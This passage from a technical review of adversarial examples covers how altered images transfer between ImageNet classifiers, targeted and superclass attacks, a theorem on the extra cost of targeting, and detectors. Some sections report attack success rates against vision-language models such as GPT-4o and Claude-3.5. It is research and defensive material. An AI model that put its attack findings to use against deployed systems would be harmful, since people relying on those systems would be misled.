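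| ViT-Base | 55.6% | 56.2% | 85.7% | 60.0% |
| ViT-Large | 62.0% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 63.6% |

The transformers predicted a class from their original top five less often than the other networks did, but they classified canines as some kind of canine just as reliably, since ImageNet has so many dog breeds. Birds have fewer related classes in the dataset, and the transformers classified them as birds less often than the convolutional networks did.

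### Within-group errors compared with chance

Ozbulak and colleagues also counted how often the new class stayed within the true class's WordNet group. They note that larger groups will naturally have higher rates but don't correct for this, so the table below adds the chance rate.

| Group | Classes | Observed | By chance | Observed ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% | 1.7 |
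| Organism | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% | 2.2 |
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 |
| Device | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 2.7 |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 |
| Crustacean | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% | 59 |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% | 51 |

The 46.9% for crustaceans is more surprising than the 90% for organisms, which looks like the strongest result before the correction. Only eight other classes are crustaceans, whereas two-fifths of random errors would stay among organisms.

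The last column can also mislead, because it favours small groups. Organisms could score at most 2.4, even if every wrong answer were another organism. Aircraft score 51, although about 85% of the wrong answers for aircraft were not aircraft.

Comparing groups of similar size avoids both problems. Canines and devices have nearly the same chance rate, but canines stayed in their group two and a half times as often as devices. Felines and electronic equipment each have 13 classes, but felines stayed in their group 51.3% of the time, compared with 12.6% for electronic equipment. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that organisms have much higher within-group rates than artefacts. This is true of these narrower groups, but at the top level the two rates are almost equal.

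At most 10.7% of the wrong answers for artefacts were dogs, since only that share fell outside the artefact group. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the canine figure, that altered images tend to be classified as dogs whatever they show.

The mechanisms behave very differently from the other groups. Of 2,814 transfers that began with a mechanism, 45 ended at another mechanism, compared with about 31 expected by chance. Yet 63.8% ended in the second network's original top five, not far below the overall figure, so the networks' outputs were still their usual alternatives, which were hardly ever mechanisms.

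WordNet groups mechanisms by their working parts, so they needn't share a shape, and a network that learns from images may not confuse them with each other. Its mistakes may therefore be understandable even if the within-group rate is low. The top-five figure doesn't measure whether a person would understand them, only which classes the network ranked highly.

### How often the chosen class survives

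The attacks aimed at random classes, not at neighbouring ones, so the second network must have ignored the attacker's choice in most cases.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), a large comparison of attacks made without access to the model, found that making a second model predict a chosen class was harder than making it predict any wrong class, even with more steps and a larger limit on changes to the image. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) tested randomly chosen target classes on ImageNet networks. When the attack used an ordinary logarithmic loss, Inception-v3 assigned the target class to 3.9% of images made with ResNet-50, and DenseNet-121 to 44.9%. A further round of optimisation raised these figures to 13.6% and 66.3%. The second network therefore often fails to predict the target class, but a good attack can succeed between some pairs of networks.

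The number and similarity of the classes also seem to matter. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) distinguished cases where the second network made the same mistake as the first from cases where it made a different one. On CIFAR-10, they used PGD to make ResNet-18 misclassify images as randomly chosen classes, then showed the successful images to VGG-16. VGG-16 misclassified 676 of them, and it assigned 426 of those (63%) to the chosen class.

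When targeted attacks on photographs of 100 aircraft types fooled VGG-16, it gave the attacker's chosen type in only 6.0% to 9.8% of cases, though this is still well above the 1% expected by chance. Untargeted attacks on the same photographs often led two networks to make the same mistake, so networks can agree on a wrong class more readily when the attacker hasn't chosen it.

### Why the remaining damage might favour neighbours

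None of these studies establishes why transferred images land near their true class. What follows is an interpretation that fits their results.

Suppose that the alteration changes the second network's score for class $k$ from $f_k(x)$ to $f_k(x)+a_k$. To win, the target class $t$ must overtake every rival $k$, which requires

$$a_t-a_k > f_k(x)-f_t(x).$$

The right side is large for a random target, because the second network gave it a low score to begin with. The runner-up needs much less. In this invented example, an attacker aims a beagle at "teapot":

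| Class | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Foxhound | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Teapot | 1 | +4 | 5 |

On the second network, the alteration still raises the score for teapot, but not enough to make it the top class. It also lowers the score for the true class, beagle, so foxhound becomes the top class even though its own score hasn't risen. If the alteration transfers mainly by lowering the true class's score, the new class will usually be one that already ranked near the top.

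Ozbulak and colleagues kept the smallest alteration that fooled the second network, which would strengthen this effect. Many images had probably only just crossed one of that network's decision boundaries. DeepFool also stops at the first change of class, and it too tends to produce the class the network originally ranked second. Altering the images further might have produced more distant classes.

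The successful transfers also include a disproportionate share of photographs that were already close to a decision boundary. In their earlier study, Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise or a uniform brightness change to the 19,025 images, within the same size limit as PGD. This changed at least one network's prediction for 9,615 of them, about half, without any attack. These images also transferred far more often than the rest.

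The ratio of a photograph's second-highest class probability to its highest helped predict whether its adversarial image would fool a second model. Among PGD images made with ViT-Large, 88.2% of those in the top tenth by this ratio fooled AlexNet, compared with 1.7% in the bottom tenth. Photographs with high ratios therefore supply many more of the images that transfer, and their second most probable class is often similar to the first. Canines make up 13% of the source images but 18% of those that transfer.

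The transformer results weakly support this account. About two-thirds of the transfers to ViT-Base came from ViT-Large, a closely related network. If related networks preserve more of the push towards the attacker's random class, fewer images should land in the original top five, and ViT-Base has the lowest share of all seven networks. But transformers differ from the other networks in many ways, so the low share may have another cause.

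Networks also seem to divide the space of images in similar ways. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the boundaries between classes in different models and found them close together in arbitrary directions, not only in the directions that attacks use. If two networks place the boundary between beagles and foxhounds in much the same position, a change that moves a beagle image across it in one network can do the same in the other.

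Waseda and colleagues offer a different explanation for when networks disagree. They build on the theory that images contain patterns that people can't interpret but that predict the class well. An altered cat picture might contain such patterns for both "dog" and "frog", and two networks that weight them differently would give different answers.

In one experiment, researchers altered training images so that one network classified each image as one random class and a second network classified it as another. They then trained new networks on the altered images, using either the first network's classes or the second's as labels, and tested them on ordinary photographs. For two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the new networks reached 50% to 59% accuracy with either set of labels, compared with 10% for guessing, so the altered images must have contained usable patterns for both classes. However,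 one other combination reached only 10.2%.

This explanation is compatible with the runner-up account. Similar classes may share many of these patterns. If they do, damaging the evidence for one class would often leave evidence for another.

### How far the result extends

A limit of 38 out of 255 is large, nearly four times the limit of 10 that Mopuri and colleagues used to compare seven attacks. Most images needed less than the maximum. In PGD images made with ViT-Large that fooled AlexNet, the largest change averaged about 20. These changes can still be visible, and the within-group rates might differ under a stricter limit.

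Even AlexNet, a network from 2012, classified all the photographs correctly. Choosing such photographs excludes images that were already ambiguous, which may make the share of near neighbours lower than it would be for ImageNet as a whole. It also excludes difficult photographs, on which classifiers' ordinary mistakes are more severe.

About 44% of the transfers were to AlexNet or SqueezeNet, so the overall averages reflect these old and fairly weak networks more than the transformers. The 289,244 transfers also reuse the same photographs, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of different photographs would.

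The most useful missing comparison is with ordinary noise, which changed the answer for half the photographs. The new classes of those photographs would show how much of the pattern comes from the attacks and how much from the photographs themselves.

### A commercial classifier with its own labels

The seven ImageNet networks had to name a breed for every dog, but a commercial service may answer "dog". In *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) tested whether adversarial images transfer to Google Cloud Vision, whose list of labels they didn't have. Under the usual rule, "dog" for a basenji would count as a successful attack because it doesn't match the ImageNet label. In the 2023 conference paper, they proposed counting only mismatches of meaning, so that calling a mug a turnip is a success but calling it a cup is not.

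The experiment used 400 photographs with 266 different true labels and assigned each photograph a random target, which gave 310 different targets. Three attacks computed alterations on four ImageNet networks together, each running for 300 steps and changing pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. One attack used the ordinary logarithmic loss, another used Po+Trip, a loss designed for targeted transfer, and the third raised the target's logit.

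One person then compared the labels with the photographs, which took about 27 hours. An untargeted success meant that none of the service's labels, of which it returned at most ten, was related to the true class. A targeted success meant that at least one was related to the target. "Related" meant that the label named the class or a broader category containing it. (The paper's conclusion states this definition the wrong way round, but its procedure and examples are clear.)

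| Service and test | Unaltered | Logarithmic loss | Po+Trip | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, no related label | 31.5% | 53.0% | 51.75% | 62.5% |
| Object detection, target appears | 0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 19.25% |
| Label detection, no related label | 9.75% | 34.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Label detection, target appears | 0% | 4.5% | 2.25% | 6.25% |

The other columns should be read against the first, which shows that object detection gave no related label for nearly a third of the unaltered photographs. It returned only two or three labels per image on average, compared with about ten for label detection, so it had fewer chances to name the right thing. The strongest attack added 31 percentage points to object detection's failure rate and about 25 to label detection's.

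Even under that attack, label detection returned a label related to the true class for 65% of the images. The results from the seven ImageNet networks suggest one reason. If networks still classify most altered dog photographs as some kind of dog, a service that can answer "dog" may often remain correct. This link is a guess, because the two experiments used different attacks and photographs.

When the service failed, it tended to return a smaller set of labels. For the target-logit attack, the number of different labels fell from 161 to 83 in object detection and from 1,162 to 1,008 in label detection, although the targets were more varied than the true classes. Object detection reported people less often and animals more often. Label detection returned more labels such as "art", "painting", "plant" and "grass". Zhao and colleagues suggest that the alterations may have produced these labels,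 much as universal perturbations push images into a few dominant classes.

This drift differs from the move towards neighbours on ImageNet, perhaps partly because the attacks were designed differently. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs for a fixed 300 steps, while Ozbulak and colleagues kept the smallest alteration that worked.

The numbers also depend on one person's judgement of what matters in a picture. For example, one altered photograph of an espresso received the labels "tableware" and "dishware", which counts as a failure if the subject is the coffee but not if it is the cup. The sample is also small. In the earlier study by Ozbulak and colleagues, transfer rates could differ by up to 12.5 percentage points even between random draws of 1,000 photographs.

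### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer in free text, so they have no fixed list of wrong classes. Recent studies of adversarial transfer to these models mostly measure whether the answer got worse, not how far it is from the truth. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) counts any change from a correct answer to an incorrect one. For captions, it uses CLIP to measure how well the new text matches the original picture.

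*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) also relies on CLIP similarity for captions. Its attack succeeded on 67.7% of images with Claude-3.5 and 67.5% with GPT-4o, both since replaced by newer models. A lower similarity score could mean that the model described a beagle as a foxhound or as a teapot.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) gives better evidence on whether the attacker's chosen meaning transfers to a second model. It alters a photograph to resemble a second photograph in one model's representation. In its examples, other models, including Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.1, mostly describe the second scene, such as a person in bed with cats, though some describe composite or distorted content. The examples were selected, so they show that a meaning far from the original photograph's can transfer to recent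 models, but not how often it does.

*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) studies a different kind of attack, a visible logo optimised to make a classifier choose a particular class. When the same images were shown to captioning models without further optimisation, the models reported the target class as an object in the scene in 29.9% of cases for ordinary photographs and 41.1% for infrared ones. A visible logo alters a picture much more than a faint change across it does, so these rates can't be compared directly with the ImageNet figures. Several of the models also share an image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, which may make the target class transfer more easily.

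Written words give less consistent results. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) adds text to images to mislead models such as CLIP. The model often chooses the class named in the text, but in a "non-negligible number of cases" it chooses a different wrong class.

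## Attacks aimed at similar and dissimilar classes

An attacker who chooses the wrong class in advance can pick one similar in meaning to the true class, such as foxhound for an image of a beagle, or a dissimilar one, such as teapot. Dissimilarity keeps weak attacks from reaching their target. Strong attacks reach almost any class, and a dissimilar target requires only a fairly small extra change to the image.

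### Targets chosen by meaning

For each ImageNet class, Filus and Cruz-Duarte chose the most similar and the least similar of the other 999 classes as targets. They did this four times, once with Wu-Palmer similarity in WordNet and once each with the class-name embeddings of BERT, TinyLLAMA and CLIP. The targets depend only on the class names, so every photograph of a beagle has the same targets in every network. In the least-likely-class attack by Kurakin and colleagues, the target is the class the network scores lowest, which can change with the background of the photograph.

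They then attacked three ImageNet networks with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the momentum iterative method and SPSA. The momentum iterative method resembles PGD, but each step keeps part of the direction of previous steps. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the image, so it doesn't need access to the weights.

The targeted success rate is the share of images that the network assigns to the target after the attack. The paper's formula has a misprint. It counts the images whose new class is *not* the target (≠ where = is meant), which would give a perfect attack a score of 0. The results clearly use the intended version, since PGD scores about 100%. With WordNet's targets, they were as follows, with the similar target first and the dissimilar one second:

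| Attack | EfficientNetV2-B0 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27% / 2% | 18% / 4% | 13% / 2% |
| SPSA | 22% / 2% | 38% / 9% | 23% / 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 30% / 4% | 46% / 24% | 24% / 11% |
| Momentum iterative | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 95% / 95% |
| PGD | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |

The first three attacks reached similar target classes about two to fourteen times as often as dissimilar ones. The last two reached both equally often.

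When FGSM aimed at dissimilar classes, it changed the prediction for 88% to 94% of images but reached the target for only 2% to 4%, so nearly all the fooled images ended up in some other wrong class. By contrast, the Carlini-Wagner attack's fooling rate almost equalled its targeted success rate, which means that an image that missed the target nearly always kept its original class. The target's dissimilarity therefore did protect images from this attack, but that protection may depend on the attack's settings, which strongly affected its results in the comparison of seven attacks by Mopuri and colleagues.

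The "least similar" classes were also less dissimilar than their name suggests. Filus and Cruz-Duarte scored every attack with the Dissimilarity Metric, which ranks the new class by its similarity to the true one in the network's own weights. With dissimilar targets chosen using WordNet, no attack on any network scored above 0.49. PGD reached almost all its targets, so its score is roughly their average rank. A randomly chosen class would score about 0.5. The experiment therefore compared close relatives of the true class with classes that were, by the network's weights, no further from it than random ones.

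CLIP's dissimilar targets were somewhat harder to reach than WordNet's. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached 1%, 9% and 1% of them on the three networks, and the highest Dissimilarity Metric was 0.57. Filus and Cruz-Duarte think embeddings are better than WordNet at choosing dissimilar targets because many of WordNet's scores are tied. For similar targets, WordNet and CLIP were about equally good, and the two language models trained only on text chose classes that were harder to reach.

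A faint version of this pattern appears in recent multimodal models, which answer in text. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on 12 such models, including GPT-5.5. Each attack started from one image and aimed at another. For all 12 models, the two original images had a higher average CLIP similarity in successful attacks than in failed ones, though the differences were small. The paper treats this as an association because it sorted the attacks by outcome afterwards and didn't deliberately vary the similarity.

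### The extra change a chosen class requires

Attacks with success rates near 100% can still differ in how much they have to change the image. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured this difference using the same photographs shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side, which changed the number of pixel values but not the content.

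They used three datasets: VegSeed (15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 dishes) and ResynthDB (pictures from 10 image generators, where the task is to name the generator). For each dataset and size, they trained 16 classifiers by combining four architectures with four levels of defence, including none and adversarial training. They then compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the most robust of the 16. The attack was a form of PGD that took small steps and stopped as soon as it succeeded.

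They measured each alteration by its mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the pixel values, and found the error that was enough for the attack to succeed on 90% of images. The table gives the ratio of this error for targeted attacks to that for untargeted attacks, first on average over all target classes and then for the hardest one.

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
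|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 / 6.25 | 3.32 / 4.50 | 2.17 / 2.97 | 2.25 / 3.15 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 / 5.46 | 3.17 / 5.00 | 2.92 / 4.15 | 2.63 / 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 / 6.46 | 2.27 / 3.41 | 2.52 / 3.71 | 3.90 / 6.48 |

These ratios exaggerate how much more targeted attacks alter an image, because the error squares every change. Taking square roots gives the ratio of the changes. On VegSeed, the average targeted alteration was 1.95 times as large as the untargeted one at 64 pixels and 1.5 times as large at 400. The highest ratio in the table, 6.48, corresponds to an alteration about 2.5 times as large.

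The fall on VegSeed may partly reflect a change of network. The most robust classifier was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. Food-30 gives a cleaner comparison because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every size. The average ratio on Food-30 fell steadily from 3.56 to 2.63.

On ResynthDB, the ratio rose again at the larger sizes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that numerical fluctuations distorted the ratio because the alterations had become so small. But the most robust classifier also changed twice, from a MobileNet to an EfficientNet to a CLIP-based model with JPEG compression, which could explain the rise equally well.

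Image size mattered more than the choice of target. On all three datasets, forcing a chosen class at 400 pixels required a smaller mean squared error than forcing any wrong class at 64 pixels (0.0001 versus 0.0007 on VegSeed).

These results don't measure the effect of meaning directly, because the study didn't rank the targets by semantic distance, and two kinds of seed are close in meaning anyway. The hardest-target figures do show that some target classes require more change than others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked every pair of true and target classes and found no pair for which the attack was practically impossible.

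### A theorem and the images that break its assumptions

The same paper proves that under certain conditions, the extra cost of a chosen class disappears as images get larger. Suppose an image has $n$ values between 0 and 1. All possible images then form an $n$-dimensional cube of volume 1, which the classifier divides into one region per class. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- Every class's region has a volume of at least $V_0$, a positive number that doesn't depend on $n$.
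- Images of the true class $i$ are spread out enough that their probability density never exceeds some finite value $U_i$.

Take any allowed mean squared error $\gamma$ and any target class $j$. With probability at least

$$1-U_i\,e^{-\pi n\gamma},$$

an image of class $i$ either is already classified as $j$ or can be moved into $j$ with a mean squared error of at most

$$\gamma\left(1+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n\gamma}}\right)^{2}.$$

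The proof relies on the fact that, in a cube with many dimensions, nearly every point is close to any set that fills half the cube. Widening such a set by a distance $\varepsilon$ leaves a volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ outside it. A single class usually fills much less than half the cube, so the proof widens its region by a further distance $\varepsilon_0$, slightly more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$, to compensate. This extra distance stays the same as $n$ grows, while the distance that corresponds to a fixed mean squared error, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{n\gamma}$, keeps increasing, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison.

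In a hypothetical case, there are 1,000 classes of equal volume and the allowed error is 0.0001. For a 64 × 64 colour image, $n$ is 12,288 and the theorem's limit for a targeted attack is 13.5 times the allowed error. For a 400 × 400 colour image, $n$ is 480,000 and the limit is about twice the allowed error.

The theorem's limit depends on the volume of the target class's region and not on the class's meaning. If the regions for "foxhound" and "teapot" had equal volumes, the limit would be the same for both.

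The researchers found that real photographs violate the second assumption. They estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its images, and wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, so a higher $\lambda$ means a smaller box. On VegSeed, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 for images 32 pixels wide and 2.91 for images 96 pixels wide. The exact values depend on how the researchers got enough images for the calculation, which was by adding flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed copies until each class had at least 30,000.

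If all the images of a class lie in a box of volume $e^{-\lambda n}$, their density must reach at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere. Putting that in place of $U_i$ shows that the guaranteed probability can be no higher than

$$1-e^{\,n(\lambda-\pi\gamma)} .$$

The errors in the experiments were mostly between 0.000001 and 0.0001, so $\pi\gamma$ is much smaller than $\lambda$ and the result is far below zero. A probability is never negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for such images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make this calculation for an earlier theorem about untargeted attacks, but it applies equally to their own theorem.

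The attacks succeeded anyway, and the added difficulty of targeting a chosen class generally fell as the theorem predicts. The theorem therefore describes the trend but doesn't explain it. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of large images, the distribution of real photographs or the design of neural networks.

### Attacks that must leave the true group

An attacker can cause a serious mistake by ruling out the classes similar to the true one, without choosing an exact target. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) compared 20 such methods, 19 of them new, in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*. They argue that a driving system does little harm if it mistakes a Persian cat for a Siamese cat, but could cause an accident if it mistakes a cat for a 120 km/h minimum speed sign.

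Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 11 groups, such as dogs, other mammals, birds, devices and vehicles. For an image whose class belongs to group $G$, their attack lowers

$$\sum_{k\in G}\max(z_k,0)\;-\;\max_{k\notin G} z_k ,$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The first term pushes down every positive logit in the group, so an attack on a beagle suppresses the foxhound and all the other dogs too. The second term raises whichever outside class is currently strongest. The attacker leaves the choice of that class to the network.

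They tested the attack on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three per class, and compared it with attacks that ignore the groups. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Attack | Changed the class | Left the group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 35.8% |
| Repeated FGSM, untargeted | 100% | 40.5% |
| Repeated FGSM, aimed at the least likely class | 100% | 96.9% |
| Group-excluding attack, logarithmic filter | 100% | 100% |

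The two untargeted attacks are good evidence that mild mistakes aren't limited to dogs. With these 11 groups, a wrong class picked at random would be in the true group 10.3% of the time. With each attack, about 60% of the misclassified images stayed in their true group. But the same repeated FGSM steps moved almost every image out of its group when aimed at the least likely class. Untargeted attacks seem to lead to similar classes because a similar wrong class is enough to meet their objective.

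The group-excluding attack imitates an ordinary photo filter, such as one that brightens shadows or sharpens detail, so the image looks visibly edited. The logarithmic filter alone changed only 6% of ResNet-50's predictions, so it can't account for the 100%. Shamsabadi and colleagues also showed 33 people pairs of images, one from the ordinary filter and one from the attack that imitates it. People reported no difference in 83% of their answers.

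A second network put many of these images back in the true group. With a detail-enhancing filter, images made using ResNet-50 changed ResNet-18's answer 40.7% of the time but moved it outside the true group only 22.1% of the time. For AlexNet, the figures were 52.3% and 28.7%. The first network had put every image outside its true group, but nearly half of the images that fooled the second network were given a wrong class within that group. This fits the results of Ozbulak and colleagues, whose images also tended to be classified near the true class by a second network, whatever class the attacker had chosen.

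Training a model to resist attacks on specific classes may not protect it from attacks on broader ones. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on adversarial images, using narrow ImageNet classes such as "kit fox". The models resisted poorly when Dong and colleagues aimed attacks at classes one level up, such as "equine" for horses and zebras. These attacks also fooled the models on the narrow classes, more often as the allowed change to each image grew.

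CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each class, so its match with "equine" is separate from its matches with "horse" and "zebra". An image that fails the broad test may still be closest to the right narrow name. The broad result shows a weakness in naming the category, but not how often CLIP would give a horse a non-equine name from the narrow list.

### Comparing activations with word vectors

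The final label doesn't show how the network processed the image at each layer. An altered photo of a beagle might resemble a teapot from the first layer onwards, or it might resemble a dog until just before the output. Dharmaretnam and colleagues, who also used word vectors to grade ordinary mistakes, devised a way to follow an image through the layers.

They compared activations with words by their patterns of similarity. A direct comparison wasn't possible because a layer may have many thousands of activations, while their word vectors have 300 numbers. If a layer represents a beagle in a meaningful way, its activations for a beagle should be most similar to those for other dogs, just as the word "beagle" is most similar to words for other dogs.

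The researchers' two-class test on ordinary images, which they call "2 vs. 2", uses this idea. Each class has a list of image similarities at one layer and a list of word similarities, both measured as correlations. (A correlation is near 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together, near 0 when they are unrelated and near −1 when one rises as the other falls.) For each pair of classes, $i$ and $j$, the researchers first removed the entries for $i$ and $j$ from the lists, so that neither class was compared with itself or with the other. They then correlated each class's image list with its own word list, and afterwards with the other class's word list.

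If $I_i$ and $D_i$ are the image list and the word list for class $i$, the test succeeds when

$$\mathrm{corr}(I_i,D_i)+\mathrm{corr}(I_j,D_j)>\mathrm{corr}(I_i,D_j)+\mathrm{corr}(I_j,D_i).$$

The score for a layer is the share of class pairs that succeed, averaged over five random sets of images.

An adversarial image belongs to one class and has the label of another, so Dharmaretnam and colleagues adapted the method into a "1 vs. 2" test. They took 100 unaltered images that the network classified correctly, none of them from the true class or the target class. They made an image list by correlating the adversarial image's activations with those of each of the 100 images. They then used the names of the same 100 classes to make two word lists, one for the true class and one for the target. The test succeeds if the image list correlates better with the true class's word list than with the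 target's. At a given layer, the altered images mostly resemble their true classes if the score is above 50% and their targets if it is below.

Here is an invented example with only four reference classes. An attacker has turned a beagle into a teapot.

| Reference class | Word "beagle" | Word "teapot" | Word "foxhound" | Image, early layer | Image, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
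| Cat | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cup | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Kettle | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The early layer's list has a correlation of 0.96 with "beagle" and −0.97 with "teapot", so the test succeeds. The late layer's list has a correlation of −0.99 with "beagle" and 0.99 with "teapot", so the test fails. The "foxhound" column is for a similar target. If an early layer produced the same list for a beagle altered into a foxhound, the list's correlation with "foxhound" would be 0.95, so close to the 0.96 for "beagle" that a slightly different photograph could give "foxhound" the higher correlation.

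### From the true class to the target

Dharmaretnam and colleagues chose 100 classes at random, with one photograph for each, and gave every class six targets. The targets ranged from the class with the most similar word vector to the class with the least similar, with the other four evenly spaced between them. They attacked Inception-v3 with 20 steps of the momentum iterative method.

Of the 600 attacks, 596 reached their target. Even if all four failures involved the least similar class, the attack still reached that class for 96 of the 100 photographs. As with Filus and Cruz-Duarte's strongest attacks, distance in meaning offered almost no protection. The limit on the alteration, 0.3, was probably generous, though. It would allow changes of up to 77 on a scale of 255 if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

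For the five less similar targets, the 1 vs. 2 score started above 50% and ended below it. The early layers represented the altered image much like its true class, and the late layers represented it like the target. When the target was very dissimilar, the score stayed above 50% until quite late in the network. Dharmaretnam and colleagues suggest that small disturbances build up from layer to layer until they dominate.

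Some movement towards the target was inevitable, because the study kept only images that the network ended up assigning to it. But the test uses only an image's similarities to 100 classes other than the target. In the late layers, a beagle image altered to be classified as a teapot apparently becomes more like cups and kettles, as an image of a real teapot would be. The attack therefore gives the image many of the similarities to other classes that a member of the target class would have, in addition to raising the target's score at the output.

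For the most similar target, the score stayed close to 50% through most of the network. There are several possible reasons:

- The test can't tell the two classes apart. Two words with nearly the same meaning have nearly the same similarities to the 100 reference words, as "beagle" and "foxhound" do in the example, so chance decides the outcome. This is the researchers' own explanation.
- The network represents the altered image as something between the two classes, which might be accurate for a beagle that has become slightly more like a foxhound.
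- Some images clearly resemble the true class and others clearly resemble the target, and the two cancel out in the average.

Running the same test on the unaltered photographs would help separate these explanations. If unaltered beagle photographs also scored about 50% against "foxhound" in the late layers, the test could not distinguish the two breeds there. If they scored well above 50%, the alteration must have changed something. Each kind of target also had only about 100 images, so chance could produce any score between roughly 40% and 60%.

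This ambiguity matters because attacks usually make the classifier choose a similar class when the attacker doesn't pick the target. The layer-by-layer result is clear when an attack makes the classifier label a beagle as a teapot, but it explains little about how an attack makes it label a beagle as a foxhound.

### Neighbours in feature space

If early and late layers represent an adversarial image inconsistently, the inconsistency could reveal the attack. Dharmaretnam and colleagues propose using word vectors to detect it. A related approach examines the image's neighbours in feature space, meaning the stored images whose activations are closest to its own.

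Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues tested several such detectors on untargeted attacks in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (2021). Their own method uses only the network's last hidden layer. For each new image, it finds the five nearest images in a reference set, then the five nearest to each of those. The reference set contains ordinary photographs and an adversarial version of each. The method links the neighbours into a graph, which a second network uses to classify the new image as adversarial or not.

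They also tested two simpler detectors that check whether an image's neighbours have consistent labels, one using only the last hidden layer and the other using many layers. The table gives each detector's chance of rating a random adversarial ImageNet image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' labels, last hidden layer | 51.6% | 51.1% | 50.7% |
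| Neighbours' labels, many layers | 89.2% | 78.0% | 68.8% |
| Graph of neighbours, last hidden layer | 99.5% | 98.4% | 86.1% |

The first two rows fit the layer-by-layer results. By the last hidden layer, the labels of an adversarial image's neighbours hardly distinguish it from an ordinary image, but those labels conflict across layers. The pattern didn't hold on CIFAR-10, where the detector that used many layers scored 51% to 62% on the same three attacks, no better than the one that used a single layer.

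The third row shows that adversarial images differ from ordinary ones in the last hidden layer. They differ in how their neighbours are arranged as well as in their neighbours' labels. The difference also depends on the attack. A detector trained only on Carlini-Wagner images scored 89.6% for PGD on ImageNet but only 63.1% on CIFAR-10.

Abusnaina and colleagues also modified the Carlini-Wagner attack to keep its images away from other adversarial images in feature space. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images lay very close to the clusters that ordinary photographs form, one for each class. The graph detector still scored 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 86.5% on ImageNet.

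These scores measure whether a detector can recognise an attack, not which classes the neighbours belong to. An altered beagle image labelled "foxhound" could get the same detection score whether its neighbours were mostly foxhounds or a mixture of hounds. Counting the neighbours' classes at each layer would answer the question more directly than the word-vector test, because it doesn't require the two class names to have clearly different meanings.

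## Whether the wrong class can be seen in the image

When an attacker alters a photograph of a beagle so that a classifier labels it "teapot", people almost always still see a beagle. But the attacker calculated the alteration from what a network had learned about teapots, so the image may contain real evidence for "teapot" that people overlook. Researchers have looked for such evidence by training new networks on altered images and by asking people which class the images resemble.

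### The relabelling experiment

If an alteration towards "cat" contains information about cats, a new network should be able to learn about cats from it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The experiment had six steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on ordinary photographs.
2. Choose a new class for each training photograph.
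3. Alter the photograph slightly so that the network assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the altered photograph with the new class.
5. Train a second network from scratch on these altered photographs and their new labels.
6. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The second network's training set looks mislabelled to a person, with dogs labelled as cats and frogs as ships. If the alterations only exploited quirks of the first network, the second network would not learn anything from them that helped it classify ordinary photographs.

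Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes in two ways. In one version they picked each at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become cats and all cats birds. These were the second network's accuracies on ordinary photographs, with those of a normally trained network for comparison:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
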